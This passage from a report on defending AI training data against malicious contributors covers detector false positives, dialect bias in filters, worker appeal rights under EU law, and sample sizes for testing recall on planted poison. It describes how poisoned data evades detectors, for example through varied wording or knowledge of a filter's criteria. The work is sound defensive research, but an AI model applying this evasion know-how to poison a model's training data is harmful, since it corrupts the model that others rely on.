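|---|---|---|
| Malicious contributors removed | 47.5 | 42.75 |
| Honest contributors removed | 199 | 10 |
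| Precision | 19% | 81% |
| Poisoned samples left | 250 | 725 |

Reviewing flagged contributors spares 189 honest people, but it nearly triples the poisoned data left in the dataset because reviewers wrongly clear almost five malicious contributors and restore their data.

The collector can avoid most of this trade-off by using the reviewers' verdict only to decide which accounts to close. About 2.5% of the people the reviewers clear are malicious, which is still slightly above the 2% threshold for excluding data. The collector can therefore leave out the data of everyone the detector flagged, pay for it as usual, and close only the accounts that reviewers confirm as malicious. This leaves 250 poisoned samples in the dataset and wrongly closes ten accounts. It also leaves 19,900 clean samples unused, about 2% of the dataset. New work from the cleared accounts should also be quarantined, since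 a few of them still belong to malicious contributors.

The reviewers' 90% success rate is an assumption and may be too high. The labelling experts in Zeng's experiment missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. If reviewers did as badly on whole accounts and the collector restored the data of everyone they cleared, more than 4,300 of the 5,000 poisoned samples would remain.

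Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences from training data. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. They were judging harmful content, not sabotage, so the figure may not apply to reviews of flagged contributors. A collector can test its own reviewers by adding some known honest and known malicious accounts to their queue.

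### What it costs to filter clean data

Filtering has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. The combined filter in SafetyMix slightly raised the error rate when every contributor was honest, and TraceGuard removed up to a fifth of a clean dataset.

The number of clean samples removed is a poor predictor of how much filtering harms a model's performance. Li and colleagues studied why models sometimes did worse on ordinary tasks after TraceGuard had filtered their data. In one case, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. It fell to 70% when they removed only the poison that TraceGuard had found and kept every clean sample, so wrongful removals weren't the main cause. Removing the same number of clean samples at random left accuracy at 93%. But in another case, removing clean samples at random cut accuracy from 55% to 28%.

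Removing clean data by mistake may also strengthen the remaining poison. In a third case, removing clean samples at random raised the attack's success rate from 81% to 94%, perhaps because the poison then made up a larger share of the data. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

Filters may also remove much more from some groups than from others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the banned-word list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model assigned the dialect labels, so some may be wrong. Quality filters can have a similar effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites a finding that the filter used for GPT-3, an early large language model, was more likely to rate text from wealthier, urban and larger schools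 as high quality.

Stranisci's team compared four filters on web sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The choice of filter matters a great deal, since the list also flagged 99% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while HateBERT, a trained classifier, flagged 0.4%. Two students who read some of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them, although the researchers had chosen many of these because the automated systems gave conflicting results.

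These filters look for offensive or low-quality text, and their error rates don't apply directly to poison detectors. But poison detectors can also treat groups unequally. Li's team ran TraceGuard on a clean mixture with equal numbers of samples from four sources, and it removed 41% of the samples from one source and 6% from another. Even strong agreement between its measures didn't guarantee that a sample was poisoned. In a clean dataset from the first source alone, TraceGuard removed 43% of the samples that looked extreme on at least three of its six features. This supports the researchers' warning that a removal doesn't prove malice.

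An average false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose 5% of the honest contributors in the running example write in an unfamiliar dialect, and the detector flags 20% of them but about 1% of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is still 2%, but half of the people wrongly flagged come from that group. Discarding all flagged data would therefore remove a fifth of the project's examples in that dialect. The collector should recruit more people from the group or have trusted speakers of the dialect check the data.

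### Notice and appeal for paid workers

A wrongly flagged worker needs to know what happened and have a way to contest it. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets out such a procedure for work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers online freelancing and remote micro-tasks, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), so it can apply to data labelling.

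Under the Directive:

1. A person, not a program, must decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.
2. If an automated system supported the decision, the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. The same applies to a refusal to pay.
3. The worker can discuss the decision with a competent contact person and ask for a review. The platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
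4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

Leaving samples out of training but still paying for them probably doesn't trigger these duties, because it doesn't affect the contributor's account or pay. This is another reason to separate the two decisions.

In practice, workers may have to wait for these rights. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). In June, the International Labour Organization adopted a wider agreement, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8. It expressly covers data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The Convention, which countries still have to ratify, lets workers request a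 written explanation when an automated decision has serious consequences for them, and a review involving a human when it suspends them or leaves their work unpaid, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains.

Giving workers reasons for a flag conflicts with keeping the detector secret. Banerjee and Aarne recommend confidentiality because attackers who understand a filter can design poisoned data that passes it. But the Directive requires platforms to tell workers the main factors in automated decisions and how much each one matters. A platform could tell a worker that their account shared 12 unusual wrong answers with three others, without revealing the cutoff or which tasks were gold questions. An honest worker could then offer a specific explanation, such as that two of the accounts belong to family members.

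An appeal should depend on facts a reviewer can check, because a good explanation is weak evidence of honesty. The reviewer could look at payment records or ask the worker to redo some tasks under observation. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, and appealing should never count as evidence of guilt.

### Testing on planted poison

Real malicious contributors don't identify themselves, so a collector can't measure recall from ordinary project data. It has to plant cases whose answers it knows:

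1. Copy a batch of real contributions into sealed storage that no training run can read.
2. Have someone outside the detection team plant poisoned samples and malicious accounts, then keep the list of them secret.
3. Use separate clean data to set the detector's cutoff, so that it wrongly flags no more than a chosen share of honest contributors, such as 0.5%.
4. Run the detector on the planted copy without changing any settings, then on a copy with nothing planted.
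5. Report recall for each type of attack, and the false-positive rate overall and for each group, with confidence intervals.
6. Delete the planted copy and design new cases for the next test.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples for the narrower purpose of checking whether someone has tampered with a filter. If a filter suddenly misses samples it used to catch, an attacker may have weakened or replaced it.

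The planted attacks should include types that were not used to tune the detector. Li's team kept the same settings for all 19 attacks and used the poison labels only to calculate the results. The team also changed the pretrained model that TraceGuard uses to compare pictures and text. One such change cut recall on one attack from 100% to 1% and raised it on another from 0% to nearly 100%. A collector should therefore test the exact version it plans to use and repeat the test after every update.

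Average recall can be misleading when a test combines several attacks. TraceGuard found 70% of the poison in one of Li's four-attack mixtures and 86% in another. Recall was higher in the second largely because it contained fewer samples from one attack, which TraceGuard missed almost entirely in both mixtures.

To test contributor-level detection, the collector could hire people to register, build a reputation and choose tasks as malicious contributors would, over several weeks, with their data going only to the sealed copy. Pasting bad samples into existing accounts isn't a realistic test because it leaves out this behavior.

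The collector can use its real data for the run with nothing planted. That data may contain some unknown malicious contributors, but if they are rare, they hardly affect the measured false-positive rate. In the running example, the detector flags 246.5 of 10,000 people on average. At most 50 of them are malicious, so the false-positive rate must be between 2.0% and 2.5%.

### How many planted cases a recall claim needs

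A test with 50 planted contributors is too small to show that a detector has 98% recall. If the detector catches 49 of them, its measured recall is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method that Stranisci's team also used, runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. In the running example, a recall of 89.5% would leave 525 of the 5,000 poisoned samples in the data instead of the target of 100. If the detector caught 490 of 500 planted contributors, the interval would narrow to 96.4% to 98.9%, so the true recall could still be below 98%.

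To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 98%, the collector needs a result that a worse detector would achieve less than 5% of the time. If the detector catches every planted case, the number needed, n, satisfies

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98), or 149 after rounding up. Every miss raises the number.

| Planted cases missed | Planted cases needed to support 98% recall |
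|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 5 | 523 |

The collector should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the claim unreliable. Many good detectors also fail a small test. A detector with a true recall of 99% has only a 22% chance of catching all 149 cases, but a 58% chance of missing at most five out of 523.

These numbers apply to each type of attack separately, so supporting the claim for ten types takes at least 1,490 planted cases. They also hold only if the cases are independent. If one script runs 149 similar accounts, the detector may catch or miss all of them together, and the test provides little evidence about other attackers. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, raising a filter's recall from 99% to 99.9% would increase the poison an attacker needs from about 29 million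 tokens to 287 million. But demonstrating 99.9% recall would take 2,995 planted cases without a miss.

The same formula applies to false positives. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.5%, the collector needs to test the detector on at least 598 honest contributors and have it flag none of them. The dialect group in the example has only about 498 honest members, so the collector would have to recruit more to show this for that group.

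Measuring errors by group raises a legal problem in the EU, because the Directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, religion or disability. Testers who volunteer this information would be a safer source than guesses about the workforce. A collector could also compare groups of texts instead of groups of people. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 automated filters on texts in African American Language and put their scores on a common scale so that the filters could be compared.

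A good test result goes out of date as contributors learn what gets an account closed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading AI models. A collector can do the same on a smaller scale by giving testers the reasons stated in recent removal notices and asking them to avoid detection. Each round should measure both recall and false positives. When Li's team varied the wording of one attack, TraceGuard missed most of the poison and wrongly removed 9.9% of the clean data, up from 5.3%.
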